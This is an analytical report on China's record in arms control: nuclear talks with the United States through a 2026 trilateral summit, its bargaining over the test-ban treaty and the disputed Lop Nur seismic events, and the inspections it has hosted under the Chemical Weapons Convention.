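The Diplomat (2024) recounts that the Biden administration sought less, concentrating on reducing risks with proposals such as an agreement to give notice of missile launches. In November 2023, shortly before Biden and Xi met in California, officials from the two countries held talks on nuclear arms control. China declined to follow up on the talks, and in July 2024 it announced that it had suspended them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. That month its diplomats presented their working paper on mutual no-first-use.

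According to Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, the message from Chinese officials was that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. Rust accepts much of this and considers a more stable and respectful relationship a necessary foundation for arms control. But risk-reduction talks are most useful when relations are bad, which is when this approach rules them out.

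Trump renewed the invitation after he returned to office. China rejected it in 2025, shortly before it paraded its new missiles through Beijing. Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute treats this sequence as a reason for a firmer American response. With New START close to expiring, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing its central limits while Russia and the United States worked out a replacement. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) describes how Trump turned him down and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China. The treaty expired in February 2026.

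On 27 February China again refused to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks, calling the American demand "unfair and unrealistic" (Yeni Şafak, *China rejects US demand to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks*, 2026). In March the Communist Party's main newspaper ran a commentary describing American arms control as a "trap" (Tracking People's Daily, *China's 2026 Legislative Agenda*, 2026). Yet China wanted the United States and Russia to keep their limits, and in April it urged Washington to consider Putin's offer (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document*, 2026).

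This is consistent with the demand that the largest arsenals shrink first, and China also had a direct interest in the treaty. New START capped the warheads that the United States could deploy, which made a disarming strike on hundreds of Chinese missiles harder, and it required nothing of China. According to Zhao, Washington let the treaty lapse because it did not want limits that left China out. China's refusal to join therefore helped to end a limit on the weapons that threaten it.

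### The Shenzhen declaration

Chinese officials repeated their position twice in one day in October 2026. The foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's nuclear forces were not remotely on the scale of America's and Russia's, and that asking it to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, as Meng Yaxu (2026) reported for the Chinese news site ifeng. At the United Nations, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called for drastic cuts by "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Russia has the largest arsenal by most estimates, but Li evidently meant the United States, because he went on to criticise the pursuit of "the world's most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent", a phrase from Trump's National Security Strategy.

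Some talks were nevertheless under way. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes a private meeting of the five NPT nuclear powers in New York that October and quiet contacts between Washington and Beijing about China's growing arsenal. Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reported that the two governments were also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. Senior Chinese officials denied having proposed such visits.

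On 19 November Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. The nuclear part of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) is two sentences long. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no timetable.

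Two details suggest that China's position might be loosening. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would negotiate. That morning, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. If his account is accurate, China was willing to stop while the United States kept roughly 1,700 of its about 3,700 warheads, nearly three times China's estimated 620.

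The evidence for either is thin. Trump is the only source for the offer. It does not appear in the account of the meeting by Xinhua, China's official news agency, *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). The usual demand would have embarrassed Xi's two guests, Putin and Trump, and his officials had repeated that demand a month before the meeting.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the outcome useful but "woefully insufficient". He wants the five powers to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. China would give up less under a freeze than under cuts, but a freeze would preserve the American lead, and Chinese officials have always resisted limits of that kind. It would also be hard to verify. Analysts can count silos and submarines from satellite images, but nobody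 could tell whether China's warhead stockpile had grown without knowing its initial size.

A smaller effort aims to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In November 2026 former senior American officials and experts from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss the subject, according to NTI (2026). If China is moving towards launch on warning, this may be the most urgent subject, and the two sides can discuss it without revealing how many weapons they have.

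### Two readings of the refusal

Chinese officials regard the pledge as a contribution that others have failed to match. In the white paper they call their commitment to no-first-use "the most practical measure of transparency", and say that China has the most stable and predictable nuclear policy of any nuclear power. In Xinhua's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent, predictable* (2026), a defence ministry spokesperson answered questions about the build-up in almost the same words. The argument has some merit, since the wording of the pledge has hardly changed in six decades, and a mutual promise, if both sides believed it, would address the danger of war more directly than a cap on warheads. But a steady policy on use does not show how large the force will become, and the spokesperson had been asked about its growth.

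Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, calls China's nuclear restraint a myth and thinks the build-up has political causes. In Foreign Affairs, he argues that Chinese leaders expect a stronger arsenal to make Washington treat them as equals and stay away from their core interests. They have seen Trump's caution over Taiwan as proof that this works. Zhao notes that China made its clearest commitment to faster nuclear expansion in early 2021, after the first Trump administration had attacked its political system during the pandemic. Those attacks can explain why the expansion accelerated but not why it began, because China was already digging the new silo fields in March 2020 and must have planned them earlier.

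His stronger argument is that refusing talks damages stability even by Beijing's own standards. China says it wants a calm relationship in which neither side fears attack. By rejecting negotiations, openness and even basic confidence-building measures, it has left Americans with little faith in cooperation and encouraged them to expand their nuclear forces and missile defences. Chinese planners then cite this expansion as a reason to build more. Beijing could reply, perhaps rightly, that Washington would have built Golden Dome anyway. The loss of New START is harder to dismiss, because Washington gave China's absence as the reason.

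Zhao does not think a mutual no-first-use agreement would solve the problem either, because neither government would believe the other. He proposes that they first discuss what each would need to see in the other's forces to believe such a promise. China might disclose more about its shorter-range nuclear missiles, and the United States might limit the nuclear weapons it deploys in Asia in return for limits on those missiles. He also warns that Xi's purges of the missile force have left generals afraid to support anything as politically risky as arms control.

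Feng (2026) argues more cynically in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat of ending it, to extract concessions. The 2024 suspension fits this description, but it does not appear to have won China much, and China has also turned down talks it could have used this way.

Perkovich's conversation in 2019 suggests why. His Chinese contact wanted Beijing to accept the American invitation and offer not to exceed 600 nuclear weapons if the United States and Russia each came down to that number. Perkovich answered that neither country would consider it. When asked what Washington would offer China instead, he had no answer, and neither did anyone he had spoken to in the administration. The contact doubted that China's leaders would join in any case, because they feared that agreeing on one issue would only bring more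 demands.

The figure of 600 in that exchange came from an American intelligence forecast for about 2029, and the contact dismissed such forecasts as always much too high. China reached 600 by 2025. The ceiling he had in mind would have required no cuts in 2019, but China would now have to give up weapons to meet it. Each year of growth makes a cap harder for China to accept, although it may also make Washington more willing to offer concessions in return for one.

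The concession that American specialists discuss most is political. In a later paper, Perkovich argues that the United States should declare mutual vulnerability, openly admitting that neither country can escape the other's retaliation. Rust says that China has sought this for decades. The declaration would require no cuts, and it would address China's fear that Washington hopes to disarm it in a first strike. No American government has made the offer, so it is unknown whether China would give numbers in return.

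So far China has maintained its no-first-use pledge, given no count of its weapons, and let bilateral talks depend on its wider relationship with the United States. Its officials met the Americans when a summit with Biden was near, stopped the talks because of Taiwan, and agreed to a new dialogue after a year of summits with Trump. That timing supports Xiao's view that Chinese diplomats expect trust to come before cooperation. But better relations have not led China to accept numerical limits. It refused them in 2020, when relations were very bad, and again in October 2026, a month before Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen.

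## The nuclear test ban

China has refused almost every limit on its nuclear weapons, but in 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty left China with a small fraction of America's testing experience, so the decision to sign suggests that Chinese leaders don't object to every limit that keeps China behind.

China stayed out of the first test ban. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. China, which had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, denounced the treaty as a fraud. Wu writes that the three powers had tried to bring China into the treaty to prevent it from developing nuclear weapons. Later American and Soviet proposals to restrict testing reinforced Beijing's view of arms control as a tool of the superpowers. China's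 complaint about the 1963 treaty was fair, because the treaty would have hindered China far more than countries that already knew how to test underground.

### Bargaining in Geneva

Talks on a complete ban began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. The fullest history is *Unfinished Business* (2009) by Johnson, a disarmament campaigner who reported on the talks as they happened. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998), which Zou Yunhua wrote for CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, is more sympathetic to China. The two accounts broadly agree on what China wanted.

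China's most unusual demand was to keep the right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technology for ever. The Americans and Soviets had both tried such explosions and abandoned them after finding environmental problems and little economic benefit. The main objection was that a device for a peaceful explosion is essentially the same as a bomb, so research on peaceful explosions is also weapons research. China offered to restrict the right to the five recognised nuclear powers, under strict monitoring. India then proposed adding any country that had already conducted a peaceful explosion, which would have included India because it described its own 1974 test as peaceful.

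Most delegations assumed that China would eventually trade this demand for something it valued more. On 6 June 1996 Sha accepted a temporary ban on peaceful explosions, and Canada helped him draft a procedure for lifting it. Any member can ask a review conference to consider allowing them, but the conference must agree by consensus. A second conference must then amend the treaty, also by consensus, so a single country can block the idea at either stage. Johnson thinks that by then Beijing had staked so much prestige on the point that it could have wrecked the treaty. Zou lists two issues on which China held firm late in the talks: abuse of inspections and the conditions for the treaty to take effect. The omission of peaceful explosions fits better with the view that the demand was a bargaining chip, although Zou was writing after China had given way.

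The dispute over inspections was more serious. The United States wanted any government to be able to request an inspection using evidence from its own national technical means, such as spy satellites. American negotiators cited Iraq, whose large nuclear programme was discovered only in 1991, as proof that international monitoring could miss things. China wanted to exclude evidence from national technical means completely. Sha complained of a "self-assumed mandate as a 'world police'", and China, like Pakistan, said it had already suffered from false American intelligence. The Independent reported during the talks that China feared the West would use inspections to spy.

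China lost most of this argument. Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the talks, allowed governments to use national intelligence as long as they obtained it in line with "generally recognised principles of international law", a phrase that negotiators understood to exclude espionage. He also put on record that inspections would respect sovereignty. China had wanted up to three weeks to consider an inspection request and prepare, but the treaty requires inspectors to arrive within about a week of the request.

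China did better on voting. Under the treaty, a 51-member Executive Council must approve each inspection. Ramaker's draft of May 1996 required a simple majority, which the United States could accept, but Sha called it unacceptable. China wanted two thirds. The United States and China negotiated directly and settled on 30 votes, which was the only substantive change to Ramaker's June text.

| Rule | Votes needed | Members who can block by not voting in favour |
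|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 26 | 26 |
| Agreed rule | 30 | 22 |
| Two thirds | 34 | 18 |

The agreed number is exactly halfway between the two positions. China worried that the United States and its allies would outnumber it. North America and Western Europe have ten seats, and Eastern Europe has seven. If all 17 members backed an American request for an inspection, it would need nine more votes under a simple majority and 13 under the agreed rule. China therefore made inspections harder to start but did not obtain a veto.

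### Why China signed

The ban left China with 45 tests to America's 1,050. Wu thinks it locked China's programme at a low technical level, particularly in the reliability of its warheads and the design of new ones. One more test would have added about 2% to China's total and 0.1% to America's, so the ban plausibly held China back more. An opinion article in China Daily (2014) describes Washington's purpose as securing the "overwhelming superiority" of its arsenal in both quantity and quality. It also notes that Britain, too, had carried out 45 tests. However, Britain had American help with its weapons.

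Chinese officials usually explain the decision to stop testing as one of principle. In July 2026 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that it had answered the demands of the many countries without nuclear weapons. Zou adds more practical reasons. Economic growth was Beijing's priority and needed peaceful surroundings, China wanted to follow the international trend, and it already had an effective force for self-defence.

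Foreign observers put more weight on pressure. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) recalls speculation that China had yielded to international opinion or to Japan's partial suspension of aid. China had certainly become isolated. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent as part of a bargain that included finishing a test ban by 1996. After France ended its tests in January 1996, China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing. Refusing to sign the ban would have annoyed nearly every country without nuclear weapons, including the developing countries whose support Beijing claimed.

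But pressure did not make China stop early. In June 1996, Canada deplored a test China had just carried out and asked it to cancel the next one, according to Conference on Disarmament records. China had announced that it would carry out one more test and then stop by the end of September. It held that test on 29 July and declared its moratorium the same day.

The timing suggests that China waited to sign until it had finished the tests it needed. In 1986 two leading weapons designers, Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, foresaw a ban and urged the leadership to speed up testing before the superpowers, whose own designs were mature, brought one about. Their advice explains the last decade of tests better than it explains the decision to sign, since China could have stopped testing without joining a treaty. But weapons scientists were also involved in the diplomacy. Li Bin, the physicist who later predicted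 more Chinese openness, came from a weapons research institute and joined the delegation in 1996, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

The most convincing account is that once China's test series had produced designs good enough for a small retaliatory force, further tests mattered less to it than avoiding the embarrassment of being the only country still testing. A government that wants enough weapons, rather than as many as its rival, can tolerate a frozen gap, though this may not carry over to AI, where nobody knows what "enough" would be. The treaty also applied the same rule to everyone and did not require China to reveal the size of its arsenal. This evidence suggests that the complaint about frozen gaps is real but can be outweighed.

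### Listening for explosions

The treaty's International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2026) said in February that it had certified 307 of them. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases that can escape from an underground blast. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, where analysts look for events that might be explosions. The system has detected all six North Korean tests, including the small one in 2006, when the network was only about 60% complete.

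An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so it produces strong compression waves. An earthquake happens when two masses of rock slip past each other, which usually produces stronger sideways, or shear, waves. Comparing the two types of wave helps analysts tell explosions from earthquakes. Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, but radioactive gas can show that it was nuclear if enough leaks out and the wind carries it to a monitoring station.

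China has been slow to get its share of the network certified. According to the CTBTO, 11 of the 337 facilities are in China. The organisation certified the first in December 2016, twenty years after China signed the treaty, and had certified five within a year. CGTN's *China plays bigger role in nuclear nonproliferation* presents this as evidence of a growing Chinese contribution. The CTBTO certified the sixth, a station in Kunming, in August 2025. So 55% of China's facilities are certified, compared with 91% for the network as a whole.

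Certification means that a station meets the organisation's technical standards. Stations can operate without it, and ten of the Chinese ones have, so the delay has not left China unmonitored. Some of the most useful stations for watching China are also outside the country, such as the one at Makanchi in Kazakhstan. China has been more helpful with inspections than its bargaining in Geneva suggests. It hosted an international workshop on them in Yangzhou in 2013, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that it donated two radioactive gas detectors to an inspection exercise in Jordan in 2014.

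Inspections under the treaty cannot begin until it takes effect, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, the United States, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but have no ratification in force, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China is partly responsible for this strict condition, because it insisted that every country able to test, including India, join first.

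The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. According to The Independent, Sha told reporters afterwards that China would honour its commitment and would not test before its legislature ratified the treaty. The treaty has been before the National People's Congress for years, and in 2013 the foreign ministry said it was confident that China would "never become the obstacle" to it. The China Daily article was more candid about the delay, predicting that China would definitely ratify if the United States did. The United States announced in 2025 that it was not pursuing ratification. China could ratify alone with little military disadvantage if it really does not intend to test, but the treaty would still lack eight other required ratifications, and inspections would still be unavailable.

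### The accusations about Lop Nur

China carried out its nuclear tests at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang. In 2019 the US State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but it did not conclude that China had broken the test ban treaty. The department went further on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

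Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details later that month. According to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), he said that the Makanchi station had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur that looked like a single explosion and was inconsistent with mining or an earthquake.

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, confirmed that its sensors detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans gave. The coordinates he published are roughly 60 kilometres apart, though estimates for such faint signals can be well off. He said that the network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, that both events were far below this level, and that nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a small signal, with compression waves that were strong compared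 with its shear waves. Explosions produce this pattern, but natural earthquakes can look similar when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, no other government had confirmed it by mid-February.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The suspicion is understandable, since President Trump had ordered a return to testing "on an equal basis" with other countries the previous October, and DiNanno mentioned the order just before making his accusation. But American concerns about Lop Nur predate Trump's order, and China has not explained the seismic events. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that Li Song, China's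 ambassador in Vienna, instead cited an earlier CTBTO statement that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. That statement cannot rule out a test, because one of the alleged size could be too small for the network to identify.

### Why small tests are hard to settle

DiNanno accused China of hiding the explosion by "decoupling", which means setting it off in a large underground cavity. The gas has room to expand before it reaches the walls, so the rock shakes less. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which put the greatest known reduction at a factor of 70, in a salt dome. Its estimate for hard rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur, was a factor of 20 to 40.

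A rough calculation shows what this means for the event in 2020. A standard formula for explosions in hard rock relates the magnitude *m* to the yield *Y* in kilotons:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5.4 tonnes of TNT if the explosion was in direct contact with the rock. If a cavity had muffled it by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been about 110 to 220 tonnes. The formula for converting magnitude to yield comes from larger explosions, so these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. They are compatible with the American account, but a five-tonne chemical explosion or a minor earthquake would produce the same magnitude.

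Better seismology would help only up to a point. Analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of past tests at the same site, and two experts at an American weapons laboratory estimated in 2020 that this might reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less. A country that tries to hide a test in a cavity also cannot be sure how well the cavity will work. The United States is still trying to make such tests easier to detect, and *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary explosives in autumn 2026 for this purpose.

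The treaty bans any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small, but allows "subcritical" experiments, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting such a reaction. The United States announced a programme of these experiments in 1995, while the treaty was still under negotiation. Satellites have photographed new drilling and construction at Lop Nur, but preparations for a permitted experiment and a banned one can look much the same from above.

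Very small nuclear tests can still be useful. According to the National Academies, explosions below 100 tons can help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help to improve designs and confirm that compact warheads work. China, with 45 past tests and a growing arsenal, has more to learn from such tests than the United States, which has conducted 1,050. This gives China a motive to test, but it is not evidence that a test took place.

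Inspectors could look for things that seismometers cannot detect. Soon after an explosion, they would search for aftershocks and for radioactive xenon, which decays within weeks. Cavities, rubble and some underground radioactivity last much longer, so a visit might still be informative years later if inspectors went to the right tunnel. If the treaty were in force, the United States could base a request for an inspection on the Makanchi recording. That recording comes from the treaty's own network, so the old dispute over national intelligence would hardly matter. The request would still need 30 votes. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira are certain that the non-aligned countries will not criticise China because of American claims. Some of those countries might vote for an inspection to settle the matter, but the threshold that China negotiated in 1996 could well protect it from an inspection.

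Governments could also agree on test site visits without waiting for the treaty. During the negotiations, Australia and Canada proposed special openness about former test sites, but China and the other nuclear powers opposed it. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported confidential talks in which American officials pressed China about the alleged tests and China denied carrying them out. According to the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva, citing the same report, the two sides were also discussing new ways to verify each other's conduct. In October the two governments were reportedly discussing reciprocal site visits, which could include test sites, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. China's foreign ministry said that such reports did not match the facts. Such visits would require neither ratification nor a vote, but each government would presumably choose which tunnels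 to show.

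## Inspections under the chemical and biological weapons treaties

China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the best evidence that it does not reject inspections on principle. In 1996 China fought to make test-ban inspections hard to start, but it had already signed the CWC, under which foreign inspectors have since visited the country about 25 times a year. The treaty took effect in April 1997 and bans the making, keeping and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 members, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, checks that they comply.

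### What the inspectors check

Every year, governments tell the OPCW which plants on their territory make or use certain chemicals. Schedule 1 of the treaty lists nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas, and Schedule 3 includes thionyl chloride, which pesticide makers buy in bulk. Governments also declare thousands of plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

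Inspectors then visit a sample of these sites. OPCW (2025) gives the figures for 2024:

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

Inspectors give Schedule 2 plants at least 48 hours' notice. They give Schedule 3 and other plants five days' notice and normally spend no more than 24 hours there. They tour the plant and compare what they see with the declaration. In 2024 they analysed samples on only six of 200 visits. They found issues needing further attention on 11 visits and asked for fuller declarations after 108. Routine inspection therefore mainly tests whether a government has described its declared plants correctly, and a government with a secret weapons plant would not declare it.

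The treaty deals with that problem through challenge inspection, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls a key element of the system. Any member can demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, whereas an inspection under the test-ban treaty needs 30 votes in favour. The accused government may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108.

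Few governments would accept such inspections without some protection for secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty therefore allows managed access, in which the host hides what is irrelevant while still proving compliance. The host may clear papers from desks, cover equipment and switch off computers, methods that could also be useful in data centres. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a few buildings at random instead of opening them all. But if it keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it is hiding does not break the treaty.

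Random selection can be effective. Suppose a military base has 40 bunkers, four of which hold chemical shells, and inspectors choose ten at random to open. The chance that they miss all four is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30%. They therefore have about a 70% chance of catching the violation, even though the host keeps three quarters of its bunkers closed.

Other countries also worried about their secrets. The United States proposed "anywhere, anytime" inspections in 1984 but later retreated, partly to protect its own secret programmes. Britain tested managed access with practice inspections at its own military sites. When the two countries made a joint proposal with Australia and Japan in July 1991, a British minister still told Parliament that intrusive challenge inspections were an "essential element" of the future treaty (Hansard, 1991).

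### Checking China's count

China's State Council Information Office says in the 2025 white paper that China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. It also says that no other member has received more.

The OPCW's own data support the industrial figure. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024) reports that the 500th industry inspection in China took place that November, and that China accounted for more than 10% of all such inspections since 1997. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) counts 3,803 industry inspections worldwide by the end of 2018, and the organisation carried out another 959 over the next six years. China's 508 inspections are 10.7% of the combined total.

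The claim that China has received more inspections than any other country is safe only for inspections of industrial sites. By the end of 2018 the OPCW had also carried out 1,897 inspections at plants for destroying chemical weapons, most of them presumably in the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stockpiles. At least one of those two countries has very probably received more inspections in total than China.

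The other 193 inspections are harder to account for. The *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 146 inspections outside industry by April 2023, all of them concerning weapons that Japanese troops left behind in 1945. Reaching 193 by the end of 2024 would have taken 47 more. The OPCW counted 13 in 2024, which leaves 34 for the last eight months of 2023, though the usual rate was about a dozen a year. Inspectors may have been clearing a backlog from the pandemic, or the two sides may count visits differently. The difference is too small to change the overall conclusion.

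### A very large industry

China receives so many inspections mainly because it has the world's largest chemical industry. The ministry's report says 1,390 Chinese plant sites were large enough for inspection in 2023, about 28% of the world total. China's share of inspections is much smaller than its share of plants, partly because the treaty limits each country to 20 visits a year at its Schedule 3 and other chemical plants combined. Chinese figures imply 42 industry inspections in 2023 and 2024 together, a rate that averages one visit per site every 66 years.

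Chinese diplomats nevertheless complain about the burden of inspections. In a position paper for a treaty conference, China (2023) asked the OPCW to simplify its procedures, give inspectors less discretion in judging what they find, and spread inspections more evenly around the world. Asia already receives few inspections for its number of plants. In 2018 it had 58% of the sites open to inspection but received 42% of the visits, while Western countries had 32% of the sites and received 39% of the visits.

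China has a better case on flame retardants. It wants less frequent inspections of plants that make or use one family of these chemicals, because the chemicals now have so many ordinary uses. Those plants account for 60% to 70% of all declared Schedule 2 sites. China also helped make declarations more accurate by compiling a free catalogue of about 9,000 organic chemicals, which OPCW staff cross-checked. Both the request and the catalogue suggest that China expects inspections to continue. In November 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs again called for reform of industry inspections, while warning other members not to set the treaty aside and build a separate system.

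China has let inspectors into military sites as well as civilian ones. In June 2019 the OPCW visited a small facility at the Institute of Chemical Defence, which belongs to the Academy of Military Sciences. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes such as testing gas masks, if they declare the facility and open it to inspection.

China received 75 industry inspections from 2018 to 2022, while its relations with Washington worsened. The main interruption was the pandemic, which cut inspections everywhere. In 2022 China made a temporary arrangement with the OPCW, opened five extra points of entry and received 15 inspections. If Chinese officials needed trust before they would cooperate, inspections should have fallen as relations worsened. A culture of secrecy does not explain this record very well either, since it should affect chemical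 plants as well as missile bases.

### The weapons Japan left behind

China also has its own reason to want inspectors. Japan used poison gas in China during the Second World War and buried or dumped large numbers of chemical weapons there when it lost. According to the ministry's 2023 report, people have found them at more than 120 places in 18 provinces and regions. The white paper says they have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war.

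The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a country that abandoned chemical weapons on another member's territory to pay for their destruction. By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 weapons abandoned by Japan, and Japan had destroyed 118,620 of them under OPCW supervision. The work has missed four deadlines. Inspections give China an independent record of what Japan still has to do, and Chinese diplomats also use the issue politically. In a March 2026 statement to the OPCW, China demanded faster destruction and attacked the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan (China, 2026).

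China also had a commercial reason to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty restricts members' trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out would have hurt China, a fast-growing chemical exporter. China also gave up little by joining. It declared former production facilities but, unlike eight other countries, no stockpile, so inspections did not threaten any weapon on which its defence depended.

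### The search of the Yinhe

In the summer of 1993, after China had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but before it took effect, American intelligence agencies concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) published the recollections of John Tkacik, then the State Department's chief intelligence analyst on China. The agencies thought they had "solid gold intelligence", and Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, was determined to stop the cargo.

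American diplomats first asked the Chinese foreign ministry in general terms whether selling such a chemical to Iran would be illegal, and the ministry said it would be. Tkacik believes the official who took the question was Sha Zukang, who later led China's fight against the use of national intelligence in the test-ban talks. The Americans waited until the ship had left Chinese waters before accusing China, so that nobody could remove the evidence. Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's cargo list but could not open it because the crew had packed the containers too tightly.

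China denied the charge, and The Independent reported that President Jiang Zemin repeated the denial to visiting American congressmen. American warships and aircraft followed the ship while Washington pressed Gulf states to let it dock for a search. China accused the United States of bullying but offered to let the cargo be checked at Dubai, then agreed to an inspection at the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials led it, with Chinese and American teams present. The Americans went straight to the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. The other containers also held nothing to support the charge.

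The State Department admitted that the search of the Chinese ship had found nothing, but did not apologise. It called the inconvenience "unfortunate" and insisted that its sources had been credible (Los Angeles Times, *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*). China demanded a formal apology and $13 million in damages (Los Angeles Times, *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*). Tkacik called the affair a "propaganda coup" for China and said that Chinese officials had cited it ever since as a reason to dismiss American intelligence.

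Inspection helped China in this case, because a search in a third country cleared it of a charge that its own denials could not dispel. Some American officials still believed that the chemicals had been on board and that the crew had unloaded them or thrown them into the sea. Tkacik wondered whether China had planted the story to embarrass Washington, or whether the container had missed the ship. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that inspection will never satisfy an accuser who trusts its own intelligence reports more.

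American suspicion had some basis. Tkacik recalled plenty of evidence of Chinese arms sales to Iran, and in 1997 Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese companies for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme. The treaty now requires members to report their trade in both of the chemicals named in the Yinhe case, but the reports would not settle a similar dispute. The exporter's and importer's figures disagreed for 567 of the 807 larger transfers that members declared for 2023. China attributes such gaps to differences in how countries collect trade data. That is probably right in most cases, but so many discrepancies could also hide an illegal shipment.

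### Wariness about challenge inspection

China already feared challenge inspection before the Yinhe affair. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the 614th Plenary Meeting* (1992) shows a Chinese delegate listing the subject among the main unresolved issues in February 1992. When China signed the treaty in January 1993, it declared that members should not abuse challenge inspection to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. The affair may have hardened its position, because when China ratified the treaty in 1997, it added that it was "firmly opposed" to any abuse that endangered its sovereignty and security. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* records both declarations.

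China's *Position Paper* (2008) described challenge inspection as a tool for exceptional circumstances, with "special political ramifications", and called on the OPCW to prevent or penalise its abuse. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection of another, so China has never faced one. China's hundreds of inspections show that it accepts visits to places it has declared, on a schedule that applies to everyone, but nobody knows whether it would open an undeclared military site at the request of the United States.

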